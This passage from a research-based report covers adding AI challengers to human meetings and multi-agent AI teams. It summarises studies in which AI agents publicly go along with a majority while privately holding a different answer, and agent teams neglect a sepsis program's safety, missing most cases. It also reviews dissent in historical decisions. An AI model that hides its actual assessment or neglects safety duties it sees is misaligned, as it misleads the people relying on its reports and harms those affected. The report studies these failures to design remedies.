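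The 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues tested this idea with 96 people in Korea. Each of the 24 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior", who discussed questions such as whom to promote. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bold one, so the junior usually faced three people who disagreed and who believed they would decide whether the junior got a bonus.

Every group made one decision without an AI and another with one. In half the groups the AI posted only its own counterarguments. In the other half the junior could also privately message the AI, which reworded the messages and posted them as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel. The table shows estimates from the researchers' statistical model of how juniors' answers on seven-point scales differed from their answers without an AI.

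| Junior's experience | AI's own counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the decision | +1.17 | −0.63 |
| Overall view of the process | +0.89 | −1.08 |
| Feeling safe to disagree | No clear change | −1.40 |
| Feeling marginalised | −0.53 | +0.96 |
| Feeling influential | No clear change | −1.24 |

Juniors were happier when the AI made its own arguments. One participant said the AI had made the atmosphere "more fluid", and another no longer felt like the only one who stood out. However, the juniors did not feel any safer disagreeing.

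Relaying the juniors' doubts made things worse, with a large and clear drop in safety. Juniors with the private channel typed about 130 more characters (roughly 23%) than without an AI, but they didn't send more messages. The increase was also no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it is weak evidence that the relay raised participation.

The interviews help explain the drop. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Only the junior knew that the seniors were ignoring a colleague. One junior had expected the AI to give an opinion more weight and felt "a little intimidated" when it didn't. Others found it tiring to follow the discussion while writing to the AI, or disliked waiting up to eight messages for their point to appear. One thought the AI had made an idea sound too formal, and another wondered who would be responsible if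 a reworded argument changed the decision.

Only 12 juniors used each version in the experiment, and the power differences lasted for one session. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether decisions improved. About 80% of final choices matched what the seniors preferred. An earlier report, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), also found greater satisfaction with AI counterarguments in 12 groups. Its design and numbers closely match half of the later experiment, so these are probably the same groups, and the report shouldn't count as a second positive result.

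By default, an AI challenger should therefore not pass on members' private doubts as its own. It can instead help a worried member turn a doubt into a clear objection to raise in person or submit to an anonymous round before the meeting. Where someone could lose their job for dissenting openly, it may still be worth trying to have the AI pass on the doubt as its own, but the sender should be able to edit the wording, choose when it appears and withdraw it. The organisation must also say who can read the AI's logs, because a secret channel doesn't protect the sender if their manager can open them.

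### Whether people take an AI's objection seriously

People respond more to a dissenter who believes the objection than to someone assigned to object (see "Choosing who should object"). Chiang and colleagues hoped that an AI could avoid this problem by presenting "genuine" opposing views. But the dissent of an AI instructed to oppose whatever the majority favours is as contrived as that of a human devil's advocate. Some of the seniors in Lee and colleagues' study noticed that the AI changed its position as the group's opinion moved, and they trusted it less as a result.

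To judge an AI's objection, a group needs to know whether the AI would have objected even if the plan were sound. It doesn't need to settle the hard question of whether an AI can believe anything. The AI's objections are more informative if it may also report that it has found no serious fault. Suppose one plan in five has a serious fault. If the AI objects to every plan, the chance of a serious fault is still 20% after it objects. Now suppose it may report finding no serious fault, and that it objects to 70% of faulty plans and 20% of sound ones. Out of 100 plans, it will object to 14 faulty ones and 16 sound ones, so an objection raises the chance of a serious fault to about 47%.

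An AI can object more easily than a person because it has no career to lose. It can contradict the chair in front of everyone, and no junior employee has to take the blame. Its objections may also make disagreement seem more normal, which is consistent with the juniors feeling less marginalised when the AI argued for itself.

When an engineer risks a promotion to oppose a launch, colleagues can infer that the engineer is seriously worried. An AI takes no such risk, which makes its objection easier to dismiss. One senior said that not being a person "made the AI's words carry less weight". Some people are also wary of AI before a discussion starts. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a public deliberation, and expected it to be worse, when an AI rather than a human would do many of the tasks.

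It is better to make the AI's objections easy to check and hard to skip than to disguise it as a person, which would be dishonest and would destroy trust once people found out. Lee and colleagues suggest asking every member for a short reply or an updated rating before the vote. "Getting objections answered before the decision" covers stricter rules. A person who checks an AI's objection and agrees with it can also adopt it, which gives the group a genuine dissenter as well.

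### A specification for one meeting

Suppose a committee of six has an hour to decide whether to sign a three-year contract with a payroll supplier. The finance director is the proposer, the committee is the decider, and the chair is independent. Leaving the contract would be expensive, so the chair adds an AI challenger. These settings follow the evidence where there is any, and common sense elsewhere.

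| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Control | The chair approves the AI's instructions, and the finance director cannot change them. |
| Material | The AI gets the contract, all the bids, the supplier's delivery record and a list of who knows about what. It doesn't see members' preferences until it has submitted its review. |
| Written review | The day before, the AI submits up to three objections of at most 75 words each, or reports that it found no serious fault. |
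| Content | Each objection gives a specific fault, its source, a question or test that would settle it, and what the AI is unsure about. |
| Audience | Objections go to everyone under the AI's name. The AI may privately invite a quiet member to speak. |
| Private doubts | The AI helps members word their own objections but does not present them as its own. |
| During discussion | The AI raises a virtual hand if a factual error goes uncorrected for three turns. It speaks when the chair calls on it. |

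The AI's instructions could read:

> Review this proposal for faults that could change the committee's decision. Do not oppose it merely because others support it. Give the page number for every fact you take from the documents, and say when you are relying on general knowledge. Be polite and direct, and do not guess at people's motives. Do not repeat an objection unless there is new evidence. If someone answers an objection well, say that it is settled.

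The meeting then runs as follows:

- **0 to 10 minutes.** The finance director presents the contract. Each member privately writes down a preference and the best reason they know against signing.
- **10 to 20 minutes.** The chair shows everyone's reasons without names, followed by the AI's objections with their sources on screen.
- **20 to 45 minutes.** The finance director answers the objections and the committee discusses them. The AI asks members on the list for facts that nobody has mentioned.
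- **45 to 50 minutes.** The AI names any objection that still lacks an answer and may add one new objection based on the discussion.
- **50 to 60 minutes.** Each member writes one sentence on the most serious remaining objection and then votes. If a cheap test could settle that objection, the committee can postpone the decision until it has the result.

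## Building a challenger into a team of AI agents

Some organisations now give tasks to teams of AI agents, which are language models that work in steps, use tools and send each other messages. One agent may plan the work while the others each do a part of it, and people may read very few of the messages. Such a team can fail because agents don't voice their disagreement, because the others don't reconsider when they do, or because no agent takes responsibility for a problem. A challenger helps more with some of these failures than with others, so it helps to find out which one a team has before adding a challenger.

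### When a correct minority can win

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, describe a team of agents choosing between a right answer and a wrong one. Each agent has a private answer and a public one, and sees only the public answers of the others. If its private answer matches what most of the others said, it states that answer. If not, it may state its own answer or go along with the majority. The model has three main quantities:

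- **c** is the rate of withheld dissent, meaning how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- **a** is how often an agent that has gone along in this way also adopts the majority's answer privately.
- **γ** (gamma) is the net rate of correction. It is the rate at which agents that see dissent switch to the right answer, minus the rate at which they switch to the wrong one.

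Suppose nearly every agent is wrong and a few are right. Those few always face a wrong majority. The minority loses members at a rate of c × a, when agents go along with the majority and then adopt its answer. It gains them at a rate of (1 − c) × γ, when agents state their dissent and others correct themselves. The minority's growth factor is therefore:

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The minority grows if this is above 1, which happens when c is below a critical rate:

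c* = γ / (γ + a)

If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, c* is 0.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.55. A team can recover from a wrong start if it withholds less dissent than this. Above that level, it loses its correct minority.

| Rate of withheld dissent (c) | Gain from stated dissent | Loss from going along | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 1.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.83 |

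Speaking up is useless if agents that see dissent are no more likely to move towards the right answer than away from it. In that case γ is zero or negative, and the minority can't grow even if every agent says what it privately thinks. But if agents never adopt the answers they merely go along with, a is zero, and the minority can grow at any rate of withholding below 100%, because agents with the right answer still hold it privately.

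### Measuring withheld dissent

To estimate these rates, Mansuri and colleagues asked each agent for its answer twice in every round. One went to the team. The other came from a separate request that gave the agent the same information and told it that nobody on the team would see the reply. They kept the requests separate because a model that has just given a public answer tends to give a matching private one.

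Suppose agents' earlier private answers conflict with the majority 100 times. If the agents publicly state the majority's answer in 60 of those cases, c is 0.6. If their new private answers also match the majority's in 30 of those 60, a is 0.5. The method wrongly counts an agent as withholding dissent when it changes its answer after seeing good new evidence. Also, a private answer is only what the model writes when told nobody is watching, which may not be what it "believes".

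The researchers tested nine language models on a hidden profile task, in which teams of five had to pick the stronger of two job candidates. Over three rounds, each agent recommended a candidate and could share one of its private facts per round. The researchers instructed some teams to answer honestly, with a prompt that included the line "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." They instructed others to value cohesion and avoid friction, and gave the rest neither instruction.

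Agents withheld more dissent when told to value cohesion. The further a team's c was above its c*, the less discussion improved on a simple vote taken at the start. The same pattern appeared on two of three other sets of tasks and was unclear on the third.

In a follow-up with four of the models, the researchers replaced every public answer with the majority answer, and the gain from discussion almost disappeared. When they instead replaced public answers with private ones, the gain rose only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models already gave the same answers in public as in private, so the change revealed no hidden dissent.

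Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to withhold dissent less often, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily. Most of the evidence they shared supported their own choice. When the researchers turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting in six models, teams of all six gained more from discussion. That is a poor reason to use weaker settings in general, because reasoning models made better use of evidence once it was shared. Requiring agents to disclose all relevant facts would address selective sharing more directly.

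The model underestimates how often real teams recover from a wrong majority. Those recoveries happened when a private fact became part of the shared evidence, but the equations include only answers. An objection that contains a new fact may therefore help more than the formula predicts.

### What a challenger would change

The model of Mansuri and colleagues has no dedicated challenger, so the following example is an inference from it. Suppose four agents are all wrong and a fifth, the challenger, always states the right answer. Each of the four sees four public answers, one of which dissents. The model assumes that an agent is more likely to reconsider when it sees a larger share of dissent, so let the chance here be 25%. If an agent that reconsiders reaches the right answer 80% of the time, which is consistent with the γ of 0.6 above, each of the four has a 20% chance per round of switching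 to the right answer.

An agent that switches its answer still faces a wrong majority in the next round if the other three haven't changed theirs. With c at 0.7 and a at 0.5, it has a 35% chance of abandoning its new answer for theirs. Lowering c to 0.4 reduces that chance to 20%. A challenger is therefore more effective if the ordinary agents also have instructions to state their dissent, which take almost no effort to add.

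A challenger can also lead the team away from a right answer. If the four agents are right and the challenger is wrong, each agent has a 5% chance per round of abandoning the right answer. This harm is a quarter the size of the benefit when the agents are wrong and the challenger is right. If these numbers held, a challenger that always objected would do more harm than good in a team that was right more than 80% of the time.

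### Agreement that hides disagreement

An agent that joins the majority may still hold, internally, the information it needs to produce its original answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for this information inside four models that anyone can download and examine. They used questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model must work out "Spain" before it can answer "Madrid". The agent first answered alone, and then three scripted colleagues all gave a wrong answer, such as "Rome".

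The agents gave in on 8% of questions with one model, 25% and 39% with two others, and 90% with the fourth. The researchers used the Jacobian lens to translate an agent's internal activity, while it was giving the wrong answer, into the words it was close to producing. They checked how often the original country or city appeared among the top 100 words, out of a vocabulary of more than 100,000, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated place. In agents that had given in, the difference was 85, 24 and 22 percentage points for three models, but only 3 points for the model that gave in most.

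A team can agree in public while some of its agents still compute a step that leads to a different answer. This doesn't mean that those agents secretly believe the original answer. Artificially strengthening the original place sometimes brought back the original answer in the two Qwen models, but not in the other two models. Reading agents' hidden answers also didn't reliably improve on an ordinary vote.

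Agents can become much more likely to conform when they can't see their own earlier answers. With Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest of the Qwen models, agents conformed on 8% of questions when their earlier answer was visible and on 89% when it was hidden. Hiding the answer also increased conformity in two other models, but reduced it from 90% to 71% in the fourth. A team should therefore normally keep each agent's first answer visible to that agent, after checking that this reduces conformity in the model it uses. Saving those answers also lets a challenger see which agents changed their answers and ask what evidence persuaded them.

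### When no agent owns the problem

Agents may also see a fault and leave it alone because it lies outside their part of the work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams* by having agents build a program that reads a patient's record and decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 labelled records to work with. The researchers then tested the program on 100 other records, 28 of them from patients with sepsis.

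Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, because even a perfect one would have to treat 27 patients to catch 95% of cases, at an average cost of $1,445. The agents knew about both goals and had to decide how much safety to trade for savings.

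Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders, all using the same model. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team scored about 59 points lower than the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and at most 5 for the other two models.

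Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had another AI model read the transcripts and note whether any agent tested the complete program on real records, saw that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Teams using Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours. This doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, since the researchers didn't assign them at random.

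Adding reviewers didn't reliably close the gap. In one version, a coder's work didn't count as finished until a reviewer approved it. In another, the researchers also told reviewers to test the whole system's safety and send back any work that reduced it. Making coders report safety concerns to the manager didn't reliably work either, nor did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole program's safety.

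The manager got better results by naming one of the eight coders as safety lead, responsible for making the finished program meet the safety goal. The most reliable remedy was to name a safety lead and also give all the coders a written safety specification. The table shows the change in safety score, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary team.

| Model | Single agent | Safety lead | Written specification | Lead and specification |
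|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59 | +79 | +54 | +84 |
| Opus 4.7 | +36 | +23 | +16 | +29 |
| Opus 4.6 | +35 | +38 | +7 | +36 |
| Opus 4.1 | +5 | −1 | +11 | +11 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +1 | +16 | +5 | +19 |

A gain of 84 points is possible only if the ordinary Mythos Preview team caught at most about 16% of sepsis cases on average. But a higher safety score isn't always better, because a program can raise it by treating more healthy people at $4,000 each. So the researchers aimed to match a single agent's choices rather than simply maximize the safety score.

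The safety lead was more than a challenger, because it could change any file in the project, including other agents' work. The reviewers were closer to challengers, though they could also withhold approval. Coders who had to report their concerns to the manager were closer still. The experiment supports giving one agent responsibility for a problem and the authority to fix it, but offers little support for relying on objection alone. It didn't include a lead who could only object, so it can't separate the effect of having authority from the effect of being named lead.

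The lead helped less in a second task, where agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. On average, a lead alone added 1.5 points to the team's safety score and a lead with a specification added 8.5, while a single agent scored 12.4 points above the team. In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients. An ethics lead with authority over the team, but outside its normal chain of command, raised Opus 4.1's ethics scores above those of a single agent. All these teams used Claude models, and models from other companies may behave differently.

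An organisation can combine the two roles by having a challenger look for faults and a separate owner fix them. The challenger should then check the repair, since an agent that has just rewritten a program is a poor judge of whether the new version works. In the sepsis task, the challenger might report that the finished program misses 60 of the 96 sepsis cases in the training records. The owner would then have to change the program or explain to the decider why that result was acceptable.

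### Matching the remedy to the problem

A team can use its logs to help decide what to try first. These pairings are inferences from the experiments above, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| What the logs show | First remedy |
|---|---|
| Agents often say one thing privately and another publicly | Tell them to state dissent, and keep their first answers visible |
| Agents state dissent, but nobody changes their answer | Add a challenger with new evidence and a different underlying model |
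| Important facts never reach the discussion | Require agents to disclose them, and give the challenger the original files |
| Agents notice a fault and carry on | Name an owner with authority to fix it |

### Choosing a different model

A challenger that runs on the same model as the proposer may make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the models was right on 98.4%.

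The right answer was therefore nearly always available, but a vote often discarded it. A challenger could check the minority's reasons against the statute. It shouldn't assume that the minority is right, because the majority is right on most questions.

Using a challenger model from another company can reduce shared mistakes, but it doesn't eliminate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same developer or had the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, so two leading models may share more faults than you would expect from models made by different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors in grading written work were still correlated across models from different companies, and even between language models and another kind of AI judge.

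A challenger that uses the same model as the proposer could also be too lenient. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Panickssery and colleagues that AI judges prefer text they generated themselves, although that finding concerns judges comparing texts, not challengers looking for faults. The 2026 paper also warns that looking for contradictions between answers won't expose an error that all the models make consistently. To catch such an error, the challenger needs a source outside the models, such as a test result or a document.

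A weaker but more independent challenger can find more faults than a stronger one. Suppose a strong challenger shares 60% of the proposer's faults, and so misses them, but finds 70% of the rest. It finds 0.70 × 0.40 = 28% of all the proposer's faults. A weaker challenger that shares only 30% and finds 50% of the rest finds 0.50 × 0.70 = 35%. An organisation can estimate these figures by testing several models on old decisions with known faults, as described in "Testing whether the challenger finds real faults".

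Mixing models also preserves differences of opinion. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) ran 120 simulated debates on child welfare and housing policy, each judged by seven AI evaluators with assigned values such as security or simplicity. Sela measured how strongly the evaluators' first choices clustered on one option. This measure averaged 70.9% for child welfare and 46.0% for housing when all seven used the same small model, but 46.1% and 22.9% when each used a different model.

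These questions had no right answer, so the experiment can't show that mixed teams make better decisions. Sela also cites earlier work in which mixing models did not reduce agreement on factual questions. Agreement on those questions may be a good sign, because the evidence supports one answer. The case for a mixed team is therefore strongest when a decision depends on values or uncertain judgments.

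### Separate context and original evidence

A challenger should make its first review in a fresh context, without seeing the team's conversation. Asking an agent to criticise its own work is a weak substitute. In an early version of Sela's system, evaluators reread their own reasoning to check whether it fitted their assigned values, and none changed its vote in ten test runs.

The challenger should also read the original evidence, because a team's discussion is a poor record of it. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided the facts about ethical dilemmas and news stories among several agents, then had them discuss each case for three rounds. Between 22% and 72% of the important facts were missing from everything the agents wrote in the final round, depending on the model, the topic and who could read whose messages. The facts that remained were vaguer on average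 than the ones that were lost.

Length alone doesn't explain the loss. On the news stories, agents using GPT-4.1 lost 67.8% of the important facts when they talked to each other, but only 19.2% when they went through three rounds without interacting. Discussion also led to mistakes. When Wan and colleagues gave teams moral questions that a single model had answered correctly with all the facts, the teams got 19.2% of them wrong.

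Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but barely changed how many facts were retained. Instructing a challenger to disagree is therefore not enough. The challenger has to compare the proposal with the files and point out what the team left out.

A team of GPT, Gemini and Qwen models kept 59.8% of the important facts about news stories, while a team of different GPT versions kept 35.7%. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that variety slows the loss of facts. But teams that used only one of the three models kept 32%, 65% and 72% when every agent could read every other agent's output, an average of 56%. The three-model team did only slightly better than that average, so most of its advantage over the GPT team may come from including models that drop fewer facts.

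A challenger with the original files can also catch false information. When the researchers planted one agent that spread misinformation, 58.9% of the teams' final answers included it. GPT-4.1 had spotted all of these falsehoods when it could read the full article. A challenger with the same access might do equally well, though the experiment didn't include one.

### Permanent or triggered challengers

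A permanent challenger reviews every decision, while a triggered one steps in only when certain signs appear. In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) designed a triggered challenger for teams of AI agents answering medical questions. They call it the Catfish Agent, after the idea that a catfish in a tank keeps the sardines moving.

A moderator agent first judges how difficult the question is. For an easy question, the Catfish Agent briefly reviews the moderator's answer. For a harder one, several specialist agents each write a diagnosis before seeing the others'. The Catfish Agent then watches the discussion for missing diagnoses, weak reasons and agreement without debate. Its tone ranges from a gentle question to a direct challenge, depending on how quickly the others are agreeing. The discussion can end if the team has settled on an answer and two challenges in a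 row have produced no real disagreement.

With GPT-4o as the model for every agent, accuracy on a set of difficult exam questions rose from 36% to 50% when the Catfish Agent was added. On questions of medium difficulty, agents said nothing after their first diagnoses in 21 of 34 cases without the Catfish Agent and 6 of 35 with it.

| Design | Accuracy | Questions with silent agreement |
|---|---|---|
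| No Catfish Agent | 36% | 61.8% |
| Advising the moderator only | 39% | 51.5% |
| In the team only | 44% | 33.3% |
| In both places, neutral tone | 45% | 23.3% |
| In both places, adjusted tone | 50% | 17.1% |

This is encouraging because the Catfish Agent used the same model as the agents it challenged, so a challenger can provide some benefit without a different model. But the challenger also added steps, and some of the improvement may have come from the additional computation. The moderator classed a different number of questions as medium difficulty in each version, so the silence rates don't cover exactly the same questions. GPT-4o is also much weaker than current models, which may have less to gain.

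Another possible trigger is the false-consensus score from Liu and colleagues, described in "Deciding whether an uncertainty score is enough". Their system also checks for agents that drift from their assigned role and restores their instructions before they act again. This could help if a challenger slowly starts to behave like the rest of the team during a long project.

*A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) offers measures that a program can calculate from a transcript. One is the share of a team's total convergence that happens in a single round. If the spread of opinions falls from 1.5 to 0.3 over a debate, and 1.1 of that drop comes in one round, the share is 1.1 ÷ 1.2, or 92%, which suggests that the team agreed too quickly. Another measure shows whether one agent has most of the influence. The study's measure of responsiveness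 is riskier as a trigger for a challenge, because it rises when agents move towards the group, and an agent that merely conforms could score well by giving plausible reasons.

All these triggers are set off by suspicious agreement, so they would miss a team like the one in the sepsis task, whose coders worked separately and had little to agree or disagree about. As with low uncertainty scores, triggers should therefore add to the challenger's reviews of serious decisions and random samples, not replace them.

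A permanent challenger needs to be able to report that it found nothing wrong. *When Roles Fail* (2026) reports that AI agents assigned to criticise political statements kept to that role 78% of the time even when the facts were against them. Agents assigned to defend a statement gave up their role much more readily when a fact contradicted it. Persistence helps a critic resist social pressure, but it also leads the critic to object to sound plans.

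The number of objections also matters. When Sela showed small models a summary of every other evaluator's criticisms, they tended to move to whichever option nobody had criticised, even if none of them had favoured it before. Larger models may be less prone to this, but limiting the challenger to a few serious objections is a simple precaution.

### A loop to start from

The following loop combines these choices. The "owner" is the agent with authority to change the work, and the decider can be a person or another AI system.

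```
each agent answers alone, using the original evidence
save the first answers

repeat up to 3 times:
    the agents discuss and produce a proposal
    ask each agent privately for its own answer

    if the decision is serious or irreversible,
    or the agents agreed without checking anything,
    or a private answer differs from the proposal,
    or a random check is due:
        give the challenger the proposal and the original evidence
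        get up to 3 objections, or "no serious fault found"
    otherwise:
        leave the loop

    if there are no objections:
        leave the loop

    for each objection:
        the owner fixes the fault, runs a test or gives a reason not to
        save the objection and the result

send the decider the proposal and everything saved
```

The challenger sees the revised proposal on the next pass, so it can check whether a repair worked. It doesn't see the discussion, but it should see the owner's earlier replies. Otherwise, it may keep raising an objection the owner has already answered. If objections remain after the third pass, the decider receives them along with the proposal.

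The private questions are the easiest part to cut. In the experiments by Mansuri and colleagues, a team of five needed about 35 calls to the model for three rounds of discussion, including 15 for private questions. An organisation could ask the private questions on every task for the first few weeks to measure how much dissent its agents withhold. If public and private answers almost always match, it can then ask them only occasionally and whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

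## Getting objections answered before the decision

In the loop above, the owner has to deal with each objection, and the decider receives a record of every reply. Few human organisations have a rule like that, so a decider can listen to a challenger, thank them and go ahead without saying why the objection was wrong.

### George Ball and the Vietnam War

George Ball was the second-ranking official in the US State Department under President Lyndon Johnson and one of the few senior people who opposed a larger war in Vietnam. In autumn 1964 he wrote a long memorandum that compared four options: carry on as before, take over the war, bomb North Vietnam, or seek a political settlement.

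Johnson didn't read Ball's memorandum until much later. Ball told the broadcaster WGBH that he had decided not to press it on Johnson, whose attention was on domestic politics. He passed it to Johnson through Bill Moyers, a White House aide, once escalation had begun. Meanwhile William Bundy, the assistant secretary of state for the region, had drafted his own memorandum. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on these papers, Bundy did not try to answer all of Ball's arguments.

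By July 1965 the United States had about 75,000 troops in Vietnam, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, wanted to send another 100,000. On July 1 Ball sent Johnson a memorandum proposing a compromise. It began, "The South Vietnamese are losing the war to the Viet Cong," according to ADST, an oral history association for diplomats. That evening McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser and William's brother, wrote Johnson a note about the next day's meeting. *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965*, from the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, quotes his suggestion that the president "would want to listen hard" to Ball "and then reject his proposal."

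The U.S. State Department's *Notes of Meeting* describe the main argument, which took place on July 21. Before Johnson came in, his advisers were already planning the announcement. McNamara wanted a public statement within a week, and one of the Bundys suggested that Secretary of State Dean Rusk follow it with a "statement of total unanimity".

Johnson then arrived and asked whether anyone disagreed. Ball said he foresaw "a perilous voyage" but would support a decision to go ahead. Johnson replied that Ball had pointed out the danger without proposing another course, and gave him time that afternoon to propose one.

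Ball argued that the United States could not win in Vietnam. He showed a chart of casualties and public support during the Korean War, and warned that pressure to attack North Vietnam would grow as casualties rose. He proposed making demands that South Vietnam's government couldn't accept, so that it would ask the Americans to leave. He admitted that the Communists would then take over.

Several people answered him. Johnson asked whether the country would lose credibility by breaking the word of three presidents. McGeorge Bundy called the proposal "a radical switch without evidence that it should be done". Rusk did not expect great casualties unless China entered the war. Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, thought leaving would make a world war more likely. A week later Johnson announced a large increase in troops.

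William Bundy left some of Ball's 1964 objections unanswered, but in July 1965 the president and his advisers mostly considered and overruled his objections. By then they were treating escalation as the existing policy and asking Ball to prove the case for changing it. In autumn 1964, before the sustained bombing and the arrival of combat troops, adopting his proposal would have meant a much smaller change. Ball's opposition was also less steady than his reputation suggests, and American Diplomacy's *Going to War in Vietnam* (2007) describes it as phased and sometimes inconsistent.

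James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House until 1966, thought that giving Ball regular hearings had helped to make him harmless (*How Could Vietnam Happen?*, 1968). He called the process "the domestication of dissenters". Once Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam and asked him to speak from time to time. This allowed Ball to feel that he had fought for what was right and his colleagues to feel that they had heard the other side, while the escalation continued. Johnson reportedly greeted Moyers, another doubter, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

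Thomson also described an "effectiveness trap", in which officials give way on one issue to keep their influence for the next. He was guessing about how Ball felt, and he acknowledged that things might have gone wrong faster without Ball. But his account fits the experiment in "Choosing who should object", in which genuine dissenters did better than any kind of devil's advocate. Ball believed his objections, but the role of devil's advocate gave his colleagues a reason to discount them.

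### The night before the Challenger launch

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol learned that the temperature at Cape Canaveral would be about 26°F when the space shuttle Challenger launched the next morning. Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between their sections. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

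The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed that evening from testimony. In a conference call that began at about 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's engineers went through charts of earlier leaks and test results with NASA's managers. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight.

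At that point the engineers had won. George Hardy, of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation, and one of them read NASA the reasons for launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people on board died.

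The engineers did get a technical answer. Someone on the call pointed out that hot gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold might not be the cause. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the 53°F flight had been much worse, but he had no data to quantify the danger. Lund testified that the two sides had swapped their usual roles: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

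No engineer could have proved that all the seals would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that five of them didn't fail even on that flight.

The objection also did not go high enough in the organisation. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle project at Marshall, decided not to tell the programme manager above him about it, although his deputy had advised him to. The commission concluded that the people who approved the launch would very probably have stopped it if they had known all the facts.

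### NASA's dissent process and the Starliner capsule

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of its damaged wing. The agency later wrote a formal dissent process into its rules for space flight programmes. The two sides of a disagreement write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and their recommendations. They send this to the next level of management, and the dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator.

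The first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule tested NASA's ability to handle dissent in 2024. The capsule carried the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station for a mission of eight to fourteen days. On the way, helium leaked and several thrusters failed. Boeing maintained that the capsule could bring them home safely, but people inside NASA disagreed. After studying the flight data and running tests on the ground, NASA sent the capsule back empty that September. The astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

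Here the objectors changed the decision. They had two advantages that Thiokol's engineers lacked. The capsule could stay docked for weeks while NASA tested thrusters, and the crew had another way home. The empty capsule's safe landing in New Mexico doesn't show that the worry was unfounded, because even a capsule with a one in twenty chance of disaster would usually land safely.

Formal rules gave people a way to dissent, but they didn't remove the pressure to defend the project, and the arguments were still bitter. One NASA worker told investigators, "There was yelling in meetings. It was emotionally charged and unproductive", according to KQ2, a local news outlet. Another called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in", according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. The Space Review reported that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, traced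 part of the trouble to managers' belief that their programme "could only succeed if Starliner launched".

### The Israeli devil's advocate unit

Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel in October 1973, when Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt was not ready for war. Afterwards the intelligence directorate set up a small review department to argue against the directorate's prevailing assessments. The department's head could send papers directly to the chief of military intelligence and to senior decision-makers outside the directorate, so the department had the access that Thiokol's engineers lacked.

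Fifty years later the prevailing assessment was that Hamas, which governed Gaza, did not want a war. Israeli press reports say that in September 2023 the unit's head warned in writing that the assessment might be wrong and a confrontation could be close. The military did not prepare for a large attack from Gaza, and on October 7 Hamas killed about 1,200 people.

This case is weaker evidence than the others. Outsiders know the warnings mainly from press reports, which give little detail about how precise the warnings were or what reply the unit received. A general warning that Hamas might start a war is much less useful than one that names a place, a method or a date. Because the unit's job was to disagree, its readers may also have expected a warning whatever the evidence.

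### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt wrong

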